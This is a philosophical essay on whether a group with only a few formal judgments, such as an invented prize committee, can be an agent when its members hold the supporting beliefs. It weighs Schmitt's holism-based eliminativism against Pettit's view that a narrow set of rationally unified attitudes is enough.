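# Can a group be an agent if it holds few beliefs and its members hold the rest?

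## The question and the terms it uses

People often speak of groups as agents, as when a court finds a defendant liable, one company buys another, or a state goes to war. In philosophy, a *group agent* is a group that has attitudes of its own, such as judgments and intentions, and acts on them. Philosophers debate whether any such groups exist and what a group must be like to be one. These questions belong to social ontology, the branch of metaphysics that studies what social things are and what makes them so. Part of the debate is about how much a group has to believe. Groups often act on a few judgments that they have formally adopted, while their members hold the many ordinary beliefs needed to understand and use those judgments.

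In an invented example, a committee of five people awards an annual prize for fiction. The members vote, and the committee's record for the year contains three judgments: this book is eligible, it is the best entry, and it gets the prize. The record doesn't say what a book, an author or money is, but the members know. They also know that a person wrote the book and that the cheque should go to her, not to the printer. Philosophers can call these further beliefs *supporting beliefs*, meaning the beliefs that someone needs in order to understand a group's judgments, justify them or carry them out. The question is whether the committee is an agent when it has adopted only the three judgments and its members hold the supporting beliefs.

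### Attitudes and what they do

An *attitude* is a state such as a belief, desire, judgment, acceptance or intention. It has a content, such as that the book is eligible, and involves a stance towards that content, such as taking it to be true or intending to make it true. A *collective attitude* belongs to the group, for example because the group's procedure produced it. The vote makes "this is the best entry" the committee's judgment even if two of its five members preferred another novel.

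Agency is the capacity to act, and on the usual view an action needs an intention behind it. According to Shussett's *Group Agency* (2024), most scholars therefore hold that a group agent needs a group intention, although Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group agent can sometimes form without a joint intention. Unlike a wish, an intention settles what to do and prompts further planning about the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* takes these two points from the philosophers of action David Velleman and Michael Bratman, respectively. The third judgment in the committee's record fits this description because it settles who wins, and the members then turn to the cheque and the letter.

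Belief differs from *acceptance*, which is treating a proposition as a premise for some purpose, whether or not the evidence supports it. Suppose the chair privately thinks another novel is better but loses the vote. She accepts that the winner is the best entry when she drafts the citation and answers the press on that basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* lists four differences that K. Brad Wray drew between acceptance and belief. First, a person can accept what she does not believe but cannot, Wray thinks, believe what she does not accept. Second, acceptance often comes from a goal and a policy of pursuing it. Third, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true. Fourth, acceptance is voluntary, unlike belief. Raimo Tuomela gives the example of a man who accepts that his body is a fluctuating bunch of subatomic particles, and is willing to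 reason from that premise, but has no real conviction that it is true.

Wray and Tuomela conclude that groups accept propositions but never believe them. Margaret Gilbert, who defends group belief, replies that they have assumed that a group's beliefs must share every feature of a person's. We can address the question about the prize committee without settling this dispute. If only belief in Wray's strict sense counted, and groups had none, a group with three judgments and a group with three million would both have no beliefs. A dispute about how *many* beliefs a group needs therefore makes sense only if "belief" also covers the judgments that a group accepts and reasons from.

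One widespread approach defines such states by what they do. On this functional definition, a state is a belief that the book is eligible if evidence of eligibility tends to produce it, contrary evidence tends to remove it, and it combines with goals to cause suitable action. It doesn't matter whether the state is made up of neurons or of a minute book and five people who abide by it. Shussett explains that List and Pettit take this approach, judging a candidate for agency by how it interacts with its environment and disregarding its physical makeup.

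The states must also hang together. *Rational unity* is the tendency to keep one's attitudes consistent, revise them on evidence and act as they require. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, spells it out in a series of conditionals:

- A system that believes p and comes across evidence against p must tend to drop the belief.
- A system that believes p and learns that if p then q must come to believe q or give up one of its other beliefs.
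- A system that desires an outcome, believes that a certain act would bring it about, and believes that other things are equal must tend to perform the act.

Pettit requires this only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions, so an occasional lapse does not rule out agency. Suppose the committee receives a letter showing that the winning novel came out a year too early for the prize. A committee with rational unity will withdraw its judgment that the book is eligible, and then the award. A committee that regularly withdrew such judgments but let the awards stand would lack rational unity. Nearly everyone who writes on group agency counts rationality as a condition, though Shussett notes that some, including Bennett Helm, think an agent must also care about things. Neither the functional definition nor the definition of rational unity specifies how many attitudes an agent must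 have, and much of the disagreement is about whether anything with only three could satisfy them.

### Crowds, people acting together, and group agents

In the late nineteenth century, many writers regarded the crowd as the model social object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018). Gilbert hesitates to call crowds social at all, because many of them lack the norms and commitments from which she thinks sociality arises. John Searle gave the usual example for distinguishing a crowd from people who act together. When it starts to rain in a park, each picnicker runs to a central shelter. In a second case, a dance company performs the same movements as a piece for that park. Only the dancers are doing something together. Searle attributes the difference to intention, since each dancer runs because *we* are performing this piece.

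When people act together, they do not obviously create a further agent. On Bratman's account, two people share an intention to wash the dishes together when each intends that they wash the dishes, each intends to do it because of the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and both know all this. Every attitude in that analysis belongs to one person or the other. Searle also refuses to posit a new subject whenever a few people cooperate.

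If intending something means settling it, it is unclear how a committee member with one vote in five could intend that a particular book win, since her vote alone cannot settle the result. Velleman's solution is that each person settles the matter on the condition that the others do likewise. Bratman thinks a person can intend something that partly depends on others as long as she can reasonably predict that they will do their part. A more drastic solution is to say that the committee itself intends the result, which already treats it as a group agent.

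A group agent could also exist without everyone in it acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on shared agency describes a hypothetical graduate student whose physics department receives extra money because the United States wants to win the space race. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it. But the student has no interest in the race and is thinking about a career and a mortgage.

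Deborah Tollefsen, as Shussett reports, distinguishes aggregative, plural and corporate groups. An aggregative group is a collection of people with some property in common. A plural group, as Gilbert describes it, is made up of people who bind themselves by a joint commitment, as two people do when they go for a walk together. A corporate group has a structure and a way of making decisions, and it remains the same group when its members change. The prize committee is corporate, since last year's award will still be the committee's award if two members leave next spring. Pettit includes prize committees among the groups that an outside authority has told to decide certain questions only on certain grounds. He counts a group as an agent, or in his term an "intentional subject", only if it enforces consistency on its judgments as a group. It is not enough for each member to be consistent individually.

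### Breadth, connectedness and the holders of supporting beliefs

*Breadth* is the range of subjects on which an agent has attitudes. The committee has very little breadth, since its record concerns one novel and one award. *Connectedness* is how far some of an agent's attitudes logically settle or exclude others. The committee's attitudes are fairly well connected, because its first two judgments settle the third under the rule that the best eligible entry wins.

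A residents' association might show the opposite pattern. Every group that votes has an *agenda*, the set of yes-or-no questions on which it forms judgments. The association's agenda might include questions about the colour of the park benches, the date of the summer fair and whether to keep bees. This agenda is broader than the prize committee's, but its questions are almost unconnected, since whether the benches are green has no bearing on whether to keep bees.

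The committee's three judgments, and the logical relations between them, do not depend on who holds the supporting beliefs. They are the same whether all five members know how to pay a prize, only the treasurer knows, or the procedure is in a handbook that none of the present members has opened.

*Holism about belief* is the thesis that nothing can have one belief without having many related ones. If so, nobody could believe that a novel is the best entry without having any beliefs about novels or competitions. A single person holds all the related beliefs in one mind, so the question of where those beliefs must be is easy to overlook. The question must be answered for the prize committee, because its judgment is on record but its five members hold the related beliefs.

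On the simplest account of group belief, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. Anthony Quinton held a view of this kind. It implies that the prize committee believes whatever all or most of its judges believe, which would give it a vast number of beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in the style of Gilbert. A company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another to assess the new phone system, and by coincidence the two have the same members. Every member thinks spandex trousers unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so. It seems right to say that the dress code committee believes this and that the phone committee does not. Angelo Corlett has criticised examples of this sort, but most theorists agree with Gilbert that the simple account fails. If it does fail, the prize committee does not automatically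 believe what all five judges know about books and money.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Popescu's *On Agency and Joint Action* (2020) asks whether a group could be an agent with a restricted set of beliefs while its members alone held the neighbouring beliefs that support them. It raises the question by contrasting two chapters of *Socializing Metaphysics* (2003), a volume edited by Frederick Schmitt. Schmitt's own chapter, *Joint action*, required an agent to have beliefs on diverse topics. Pettit's chapter allowed that a group's judgments typically cover only the narrow domain of its members' common purposes.

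Three claims lie behind the disagreement:

1. An agent must itself hold beliefs on many subjects.
2. Groups hold beliefs on few subjects.
3. Some groups are agents.

Any two of the three claims can be true together, but not all three. The second claim has to cover every group, including large organisations. Otherwise a multinational company might satisfy the first claim even if a prize committee did not, and all three claims could be true.

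Schmitt rejects the third claim. He is an *eliminativist about group agents*, meaning that he thinks statements attributing agency to groups are useful but literally false. On his view, a newspaper could sensibly print "The committee chose this book", but the sentence would be strictly untrue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons why few specialists accept this position. Courts mean it literally when they hold companies responsible, and people predict what groups will do by attributing beliefs to them. The second reason is only preliminary evidence, since false theories sometimes predict well.

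Pettit rejects the first claim and holds that a group with attitudes on a narrow range of subjects can be an agent if those attitudes have rational unity.

Popescu weakens the first claim so that an agent's beliefs still need support from beliefs on many subjects, but a group's members can hold those supporting beliefs instead of the group itself. Bratman's theory of organisations (2022) also gives members this role. Popescu and Pettit both deny the first claim as literally stated, and both could call the prize committee an agent. They might disagree about a committee whose members understood nothing about books and produced consistent verdicts by following a manual. The members' ignorance matters a great deal if a group's judgments need support from its members' beliefs, but it need not matter if narrow attitudes with rational unity are enough.

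One can also reject the second claim. Organisations keep archives, adopt policies, sign contracts and file reports. If they hold beliefs in doing so, a large ministry has beliefs on many subjects. The prize committee would still hold few, because it has only three judgments on record and almost no archive.

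## The view that an agent must itself hold beliefs on many subjects

Schmitt denies that groups are agents because he thinks they lack most of the beliefs that an agent needs. His argument relies on holism about belief, whose best-known defender is Donald Davidson. Davidson wrote about people, dogs and, briefly, a missile, but not about groups, so this section first considers what holism requires of a single believer and then applies it to a group.

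### Why one belief requires others

In "Rational Animals", Davidson discusses a story by Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it paws at the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thinks an onlooker could rightly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

Davidson doubts that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, so he asks whether the dog also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. In a person these would be two beliefs, since someone who didn't know the oak's age could hold one without the other. Nothing about the dog seems to settle which it has. Davidson also thinks that to believe something is a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have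 leaves or needles, and burn. He gives no fixed list of required beliefs, but if the dog had none of this kind, there would be no reason to say that its belief was about a tree.

His reasoning has four steps:

1. To attribute a belief to someone, we have to say what its content is.
2. We can identify the content only by locating the belief among related beliefs, including those that it follows from and those that it rules out.
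3. This isn't only a limit on what we can find out. A belief with a different place in the network would be a different belief.
4. So nothing can have a single belief without having many.

Davidson made a similar point earlier, in "Thought and Talk" (1975). To wonder whether a gun is loaded, a person must believe that a gun is a weapon, that it is a fairly lasting physical object, and much else. There too he declined to list the beliefs this requires.

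The third step is the most open to doubt. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson regularly draws conclusions about the nature of belief by asking what a radical interpreter would have to do. Such an interpreter tries to work out what someone means and believes without knowing either in advance. A critic could agree that an interpreter would never have grounds for attributing one isolated belief, and still hold that a creature could have one. Davidson replies that a belief has no identity apart from its logical relations to other beliefs, so an isolated belief would not be about anything in particular.

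The prize committee does better than the dog on the question about the oak. The committee adopted a sentence containing the words "best entry", so even if the winning novel is also the longest entry, nobody will conclude that the committee judged that the longest entry should win. It does worse on the question about trees, since its record contains no statement of what a novel is.

Davidson also sets a stricter condition, that a believer must have the concept of a belief. Suppose a woman believes that she has a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. Her surprise includes the belief that her earlier belief was false. Davidson argues that nothing can have beliefs unless it can be surprised in this way. He thinks that only creatures with language can have the concept of a belief, though he admits he doesn't know how to prove it. None of the committee's three judgments is about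 its own judgments. It would have one that is if it recorded in its minutes that it had been wrong about the novel's eligibility.

Davidson would not infer from successful predictions that the committee has beliefs. He imagines an observer who knows nothing about the origin of a heat-seeking missile and explains its path by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may have no better explanation and may be justified in giving this one, but Davidson says it is false because the missile lacks the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

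### Mrs T and the number of beliefs required

The philosopher Stephen Stich gave a well-known example of holism in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983). Mrs T worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply as a young woman, and in her sixties she still often told the story. In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot who had won a recent Senate race, then how the Senate differs from the House, and later what a president does.

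Some weeks before her death, when someone asked Mrs T what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer "McKinley was assassinated." But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether an assassinated person dies, and she couldn't say whether she herself had died.

Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed at that point that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly everyone said no. He uses their answer against theories that classify a belief by its potential causes and effects. To simplify the case, he supposes that the disease erased her memories and left the rest of her mind intact. If someone could restore the lost memories, her remaining thought about McKinley would again lead her to infer that he was dead. The thought has the same potential effects as before, so on these theories it is still the same belief. Stich thinks a parallel argument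 works against functional definitions of belief that distinguish beliefs in this way, and a functional definition is the easiest way to credit a committee with beliefs.

Stich is cautious about this evidence, warning that people's judgments about who believes what often change with the framing of the question and that counterexamples alone rarely defeat a theory. Some of his other cases are less clear. When his eight-year-old son says that E = mc², Stich is inclined to think that the boy's belief differs greatly from a physicist's. He also imagines future scientists who agree that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, but whose other beliefs about hydrogen differ radically from ours. Most people want to say both yes and no when asked whether these scientists share our belief about the airship. These answers suggest that having a belief with a given content may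 be a matter of degree.

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the inference that holists draw from such cases. They argued that even if holding one belief requires holding some others, it does not follow that it requires holding many. Similarly, nobody can be the only sibling in the world, but two siblings are enough. Perhaps holding a belief also requires only a few others.

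The story of Mrs T cannot settle this, because by the end she had lost nearly all the relevant beliefs. Suppose she had kept just three more: McKinley was a man, to assassinate someone is to kill him, and people who have died don't come back. She could then have told Stich that McKinley was dead, and she wouldn't have expected McKinley to visit. It would be much less odd to say that she believed he was assassinated. Stich also doesn't suggest that she lost this belief when she forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, although by then she had lost many beliefs about politics.

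A holist can reply that the three extra beliefs require others too. To believe that the dead don't come back, she must have some idea of what it is to be alive, and that idea requires further beliefs. But the number need not keep growing, because beliefs can depend on one another, as her beliefs about living and dying may. Fodor and Lepore are right that the argument, as it stands, doesn't show that many beliefs are needed, but they haven't shown that a few would be enough.

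Their objection also helps the prize committee less than one might expect. The committee has only three judgments and, more importantly, lacks even those most closely related to "this is the best entry". A committee with two pages of rules defining "novel", "entry" and "year of publication" might have enough judgments if the rules count as its own, but they would all still be about the prize.

### Why Schmitt thinks joint action needs a joint agent

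Schmitt, in *Socializing Metaphysics*, starts with things people do together, such as lifting a sofa or taking a walk, and asks who does them. One answer, which he finds in Seumas Miller's work, is that each person performs her own action, and that these actions depend on one another and serve a common end.

Schmitt replies with a variant of Gilbert's example of two committees with the same members. A college's Library Committee recommends buying a book, and its Food Committee, made up of the same three people, recommends not buying it. If the three people recommended whatever their committees did, they would recommend both buying the book and not buying it, which Schmitt thinks is impossible. He concludes that they must act only *as members* of one committee or the other, and the best sense he can make of this is that the committees act.

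Schmitt is probably too quick to call the conflict impossible. An accountant might advise a friend against buying a house and, in another role, recommend the purchase because the friend wants it so much. We might find the advice confusing, but the accountant could give it. If three people can do the same, the example shows that we need to mention their roles, but not yet that we need a further agent for each role.

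Schmitt also rejects Bratman's account, because he agrees with Velleman that one person's intention can't settle what two people do. Bratman had answered this objection with an example in which Abe pumps water into a house but can succeed only if Bill turns a valve. Bill watches Abe and turns the valve whenever, and only when, Abe starts to pump, so Abe can intend to pump the water even though success depends on Bill. Schmitt agrees about Abe but denies that people who act jointly are in the same position, because Abe's intention is enough, in the circumstances, to bring about Bill's. When two people lift a sofa together, neither person's intention is enough to make the other do her part. This difference need not matter if Bratman is right that a reasonable prediction of the other's contribution is enough.

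Having rejected these accounts, Schmitt proposes two necessary conditions. An action is a joint action only if

- some agent performs it from that agent's own intention to perform it, and
- that agent is not an individual.

Schmitt calls this view supraindividualism, and it doesn't rule out agents made up of people. He considers an organisation modelled on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a system handles Chinese symbols although nobody inside understands them. Unlike Searle, Schmitt thinks that such an organisation could be an agent with intentions. It would not be a *joint* agent, because the people in it would be like cogs rather than partners. To keep it from counting as one, he suggests also requiring that the movements in a joint bodily action come from at least two people, each of whom intends to contribute to the joint action if there is one.

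So Schmitt accepts that something composed of people could be an agent. He doubts that ordinary groups meet the requirements, which he sets out separately for intention, action and agency:

- To intend something, an agent must believe that it has not already done it and that it has the power to do it. It must have the concepts that these beliefs involve, and be disposed to pursue the necessary means, to reason on the assumption that it will act, and to recognise when the circumstances are right. Someone who intends to talk when others are listening must be able to tell when they are.
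- To act, an agent must believe certain things about what it is doing. A person who lifts a finger must have beliefs about fingers, other body parts, and raising and lowering things. Schmitt finds it hard to see how she could have these without a great many other beliefs about the world.
- To be an agent at all, something needs cognitive, motivational and conative faculties, which are roughly the capacities to form beliefs, to have ends, and to try to achieve them. Schmitt says that a few beliefs on a restricted range of topics are presumably not enough for a cognitive faculty. It takes "beliefs on diverse topics", and he makes similar demands of the other two faculties.

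### Two people move a sofa

Schmitt applies these requirements to two people who lift a sofa. If the pair is an agent and intends to lift the sofa, it must believe that there is a sofa, that it hasn't yet lifted the sofa, that it can do so, and that the job is to lift the sofa rather than lower or turn it. To believe that the object is a sofa, the pair must also believe that people sit on it, that it seats more than one person, and that it isn't a chair or a bench. If sofas differ from benches by being upholstered, the pair must also believe that the object is upholstered.

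A and B each believe all this. Schmitt proposes a test for whether they believe it *jointly*. Plausibly, someone believes a proposition only if she is disposed to reason theoretically from it, that is, to use it as a premise in working out what else is true. For instance, she might conclude from the premise that the sofa is upholstered that rain would damage it. Similarly, A and B jointly believe that the sofa is upholstered only if they are disposed to reason from this premise together.

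Schmitt imagines two old rivals, A and B, who want to agree on as little as possible, so they refuse to reason jointly from any premise to any conclusion. They still pick up the two ends of a sofa. We would ordinarily say that they lifted it together. But because they won't reason jointly, by Schmitt's test the pair does not believe that the sofa is upholstered, and so there is no joint agent with the beliefs that lifting a sofa requires. The same problem arises if we say only that they jointly lifted *something*, since the rivals may be just as unwilling to reason together from the premise that they are lifting something.

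A prior agreement doesn't solve the problem either. Once two people have agreed to lift a sofa, each will tend to treat it as a sofa, and they will probably discuss how to get it through the door. Schmitt thinks this makes behaviour that looks like joint reasoning more likely but doesn't guarantee a disposition to reason jointly. An agreement is also a joint action, so on his view the two people, strictly speaking, never made one. They were only in a situation that looked like an agreement and seemed to create obligations, which was enough to make them act as if they had agreed.

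Schmitt acknowledges that these consequences are extraordinary, even preposterous. If he is right, two people never literally have a conversation, eat dinner together or sign a contract. But he says that some of our talk about group agents is approximately true. For example, we say that the Ford Corporation cuts its prices because it regards General Motors as a threat and wants to reduce that threat. Ford's stable roles regularly produce the behaviour we would expect if this were literally true, and we can predict what the company will do without knowing what motivates its employees. Schmitt concludes that Ford is not very far from being a genuine agent. Two people with a sofa are much less like an agent, but we may talk about them in the same way because agreements and habits also make their behaviour fairly predictable.

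Ford is a difficult case for Schmitt's view. He lists many beliefs and skills that people comfortably attribute to the company, including an understanding of pricing and market competition, but he does not identify a belief that Ford needs and lacks. If agency is a matter of degree, a company this close to full agency might be an agent of a limited kind. Schmitt also varies in how much he denies, saying at one point that there are no joint actions and elsewhere that they are "rare or nonexistent".

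The example of the rivals supports the weaker conclusion better. It shows that two people can do what we call lifting a sofa together without being disposed to reason jointly, but not that two friends lack this disposition. One friend might say that the sofa is upholstered, and the other might reply that they therefore shouldn't put it down on the wet grass. Schmitt could say that each friend reasons alone and then talks, but he would need a further argument to show that they aren't reasoning jointly.

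Popescu objects that the rivals do reason from the belief that they are moving the sofa, because they move it. She relies on Aristotle's idea that the conclusion of practical reasoning can be an action. Two people agree to move a sofa, recognise that the agreement obliges them to do it, and then move it. They may be unwilling to reason theoretically about the sofa's weight or the risk of backache, but Popescu argues that they would not act if they were also unwilling to reason practically.

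This is a good reason for thinking that A and B each have practical beliefs about the sofa, but a weaker one for thinking that the pair has them. Popescu changes Schmitt's example so that A and B differ about whether the sofa is upholstered, or one of them lacks the disposition to reason from the belief that they are moving it. In Schmitt's version, each rival may have every relevant belief and reason perfectly well alone, but they won't reason together. He can therefore say that the sofa's movement results from two individual pieces of practical reasoning. To answer him, Popescu would have to show that these add up to reasoning by the pair, and the sofa's movement isn't enough to show that. She does show that Schmitt needs to say more about practical reasoning, since he says only that similar doubts apply to it.

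### From related beliefs to diverse topics

Even if groups rarely reason jointly, Schmitt's requirement that an agent have beliefs on diverse topics needs its own defence. Holism doesn't imply that a believer must have beliefs about unrelated subjects.

According to Davidson, someone who believes that a cat is in an oak tree must also believe various things about cats and trees. Some of these beliefs will concern other subjects, such as soil, water and fire. Holism therefore requires some breadth, but it doesn't seem to require any beliefs about music, money or the weather in Peru. A creature might have ten thousand closely related beliefs about the plants and animals of one forest and none about anything else. Its beliefs would form the dense network that Davidson describes, but we would not normally say that they cover diverse topics.

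Repeated applications of holism establish diversity only if the supporting beliefs keep leading to new subjects. Beliefs about trees might require beliefs about soil, which require beliefs about minerals, and so on until the believer has views about a large part of the world. But if beliefs about trees, soil and animals can give one another their content, a believer can have a large network of beliefs that are all about the forest.

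So the case of Mrs T doesn't establish Schmitt's requirement, for two reasons. As Fodor and Lepore pointed out, needing some other beliefs doesn't mean needing many. An agent could also have many related beliefs without having beliefs on diverse topics. Schmitt introduces his claim about cognitive faculties with the word "presumably" and doesn't argue for it. It may still be true. Perhaps we wouldn't call something a cognitive faculty if it could only produce beliefs about one subject, just as we might hesitate to call a calculator intelligent. But that reason would come from our concept of a faculty, and a person could accept holism without accepting it.

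Schmitt's other requirements don't depend on the claim that an agent needs beliefs on diverse topics. Even if an agent needs no beliefs on topics unrelated to furniture, the pair must believe that the sofa is a sofa and that the pair can lift it. Someone who rejects that claim still has to explain how the pair has these beliefs. The same problem arises for the prize committee, which has made no judgment about whether it has the power to award a prize. One could reply, as Bratman does for institutions, that a group doesn't need holistic support of this kind. One could also reply that the committee implicitly accepts whatever its judgments presuppose.

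Schmitt also applied holism directly to group belief in a manuscript that Popescu describes. There he argues that beliefs are interlocking and depend on concepts, habits and dispositions, and that groups don't have such a system. He concludes that statements about what groups believe are false, although they approximate the truth and we treat them as true by a sort of pretence. According to Popescu, the version that Schmitt published in 2014 only mentions this eliminativist view. His fuller published argument for it is therefore in the 2003 chapter. The main claim of the 2014 version is that anyone who allows that groups accept propositions should also allow that they believe them. This is compatible with thinking that groups do neither, so the change doesn't show that Schmitt gave up eliminativism.

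### Joint action without a group agent

Schmitt's most surprising conclusion, that nobody ever literally lifts a sofa together with someone else, follows only if a joint action needs a joint agent. Kirk Ludwig (2007) rejects this assumption in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*. He argues that a sentence such as "We built a boat" can be true even though the only agents are the individual builders.

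Ludwig starts from Davidson's analysis of sentences about action. On this analysis, "I built a boat" means roughly that there was an event of building a boat and that I was its agent. Ludwig adds that the sentence also means nobody else was an agent of that event. If I build the front half of a house and Jack builds the back half, neither of us can truly say "I built the house", although we built it together.

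Sentences with "we" are ambiguous. When two brothers say "We went to college", they may mean that each went, perhaps to different colleges in different decades. Ludwig calls this the distributive reading. They may also mean that they went together, which he calls the collective reading. Applied to "We lifted the sofa", the two readings are roughly as follows:

- **Distributive:** for each person x among us, there is an event e such that e was a lifting of the sofa and x was an agent of e.
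- **Collective:** there is an event e such that e was a lifting of the sofa and, for each person x among us, x was an agent of e.

The two readings differ in the order of "for each person" and "there is an event". On the distributive reading, there may be a different event for each person, as when one of us lifts the sofa on Monday and the other on Tuesday. On the collective reading, there is one event with several agents. Neither reading includes an agent called "we" in addition to the people.

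Ludwig gives an independent reason to avoid positing such an agent. Before people act together, there are only individuals with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. He finds it puzzling how their cooperation could create a further agent with beliefs, desires and intentions that belong to none of them. He thinks many philosophers accept group agents mainly to preserve the truth of sentences about what groups do, and they lose that reason if the sentences can be true without group agents.

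On this analysis, Schmitt's rivals lift the sofa together in the ordinary sense. There is one lifting, and A and B are both agents of it. Each has beliefs about sofas, benches and many other subjects, so each meets even Schmitt's strictest requirement for agency. Their refusal to reason jointly doesn't matter, since the analysis doesn't count the pair as an agent.

Before Ludwig's paper appeared, Schmitt criticised a related proposal that "A and B" simply refers to two people at once. He objected that it analyses two pillars jointly holding up a ceiling in the same way as Hercules and Atlas jointly holding up the sky, although only Hercules and Atlas act. Ludwig's analysis avoids this problem because it treats each person as an *agent* of the event, which the pillars are not. Ludwig also distinguishes joint actions that are intentional from those that are not. People can poison the environment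 together without anyone intending it, and two people can push the same car without intending to push it together.

Intentional joint action needs more explanation. In *Psychologism*, Ludwig considers the simple proposal that people share an intention when each intends to contribute to what they do together. He describes two walkers who each secretly intend that they walk together, and who match each other's pace while pretending just to be going the same way. Both have the required intention, but they don't seem to share one. Sharing an intention therefore requires some further condition, such as common knowledge of each other's intentions. Philosophers who analyse shared intention through individual attitudes disagree about what that condition should be, but none of the candidates Ludwig mentions requires the pair to have a mind of its own.

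Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, rejects Schmitt's eliminativism without taking this route. He holds that there are irreducibly social agents, with attitudes that we can ascribe to them but not to the individuals involved. He and Schmitt agree that joint action may need an agent that is not an individual, but they disagree about whether such agents exist. Ludwig thinks we can explain joint action without them.

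It is less clear that Ludwig's 2007 analysis covers the prize committee, because he limits it to plural subjects such as "we", and "The committee chose this book" has a singular subject. He expects to extend the analysis to General Motors and other institutions, but says that this will require additional argument. Schmitt's example of two college committees with the same three members illustrates why. If an analysis mentioned only those people, we could not tell from it which committee had recommended buying the book. In his later work on organisations, Ludwig appeals to the roles that people occupy in them, which could distinguish the two committees. He also proposes a deflationary account of statements about what organisations believe, such as that Volkswagen thinks it too early to give up combustion engines. If that account succeeds, the newspaper's sentence about the prize committee can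 be literally true although the committee is not an agent, for reasons unrelated to how many beliefs it has.

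## The view that a narrow set of attitudes is enough

Pettit agrees with Schmitt that groups form attitudes on few subjects, but denies that this stops them from being agents. For him, agency depends on how a group manages the attitudes it has. According to Pettit, a group must meet two conditions to be an intentional subject. First, its members' behaviour must give us a basis for attributing judgments and intentions to it, such as a convention that a majority vote settles what the group thinks. Second, it must have rational unity.

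A convention alone doesn't secure rational unity. Suppose the members of the prize committee all understand that its view on any day is whatever a majority votes for that day. In March they vote that translated novels are ineligible, and in May they shortlist two translations. They have followed the convention, but nobody could make sense of these votes as the views of one subject. A committee that noticed the conflict and either dropped the translations or revised its rule would do better.

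Pettit admits that such a group would be an unusual subject. It has no perception or memory of its own, although it can register and endorse what its members see and remember. It also lacks degrees of belief. One member may be fairly confident that a novel came out last year, but the committee either judges that it did or makes no such judgment. A group's judgments and intentions typically stay within the "narrow domain" of the purposes its members share.

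Pettit still thinks we should count the group as an intentional subject, because it functions as one within that domain. It acts on its goals and representations, and it revises those representations in response to evidence. Schmitt's demand for diverse topics is not part of this test. Pettit sets no minimum size for the domain, and his examples of groups with a purpose range from states to a single jury.

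### Whether the functional marks could mislead us

Someone could accept that the committee behaves like an intentional subject but deny that it is one, perhaps because a mind must be made of inherently mental material. Pettit answers that brain tissue doesn't seem inherently mental either, so this objection would count against people too.

Another objection is that a puppet under remote control, or a machine whose maker rigged every response in advance, might behave sensibly without having a mind. Pettit answers that a group, unlike these, forms its judgments internally. This is true of a committee that discusses the entries and votes, but less clearly true of one whose sponsor telephones the members and tells them how to vote, since the sponsor's beliefs would then explain the result. A committee whose members understand nothing about books and follow a manual is a borderline case, because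 whether it forms its own judgments depends on how much the manual leaves the members to work out.

Pettit also considers the worry that counting a committee in addition to its five members counts the same people twice. He replies that the committee couldn't exist without members, but it can reach a judgment that all of them reject, because of how their votes on connected questions combine. So we can't list the committee's judgments just by listing its members'. He doesn't think this makes groups mysterious, because copying all the members' attitudes and relations, including their willingness to accept a procedure, would also copy the group's judgments.

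In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a more general argument for taking the marks seriously. He holds that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and never think about beliefs. They can predict exactly how a broker's fingers will move when he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they may not notice that he could have moved his fingers quite differently, or that someone else could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks they would then be missing a real pattern, which we describe by talking about what people believe and want. The prize committee shows a similar pattern, because the cheque will go to the same novelist whether its members vote by raising their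 hands, filling in slips or sending emails.

Dennett doesn't intend this to make everything a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this would only let us predict that it won't move, which we already knew. Attributing a judgment about eligibility to the committee is more useful because it lets us predict that proof of an earlier publication date will make the committee withdraw the prize. Still, Dennett asks for many predictions, and three judgments provide only a few.

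### A robot, a sunflower and a rescue at the beach

If a narrow set of attitudes is enough, some very simple machines might be agents. List and Pettit gave an example in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and Pettit returns to it in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). A robot has the single goal of setting fallen objects upright on a flat surface. Its sensors scan the surface for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side. The robot then moves to the object, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape, distance and direction. In poor lighting, the robot may misjudge where a bottle is, and sometimes it may knock a bottle off the edge. Pettit treats the first as a failure of belief and the second as a failure of action. Neither disqualifies the robot as an agent if it succeeds under normal conditions.

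The robot represents only objects on a table and has only one goal. Pettit says an agent can be this simple. But he doesn't count a sunflower as an agent, although it reliably turns to face the sun. The sunflower has to cope only with changes in the sun's angle, while an agent must be able to pursue its goal through more significant changes in its circumstances. Pettit calls this requirement purposive flexibility. He offers no measure of how significant the changes must be and relies on our intuitions about the examples.

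The same requirement separates group agents from people who merely act together. Suppose some strangers on a beach see a child drowning. None of them can or will attempt the rescue alone, so they form a chain into the water and save the child. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but we could only guess what they would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff, because nothing about the group determines it. A company or a club has procedures for making new plans, so there is often a fact about how it would have responded. These facts need to cover only the kinds of situation its procedures can handle.

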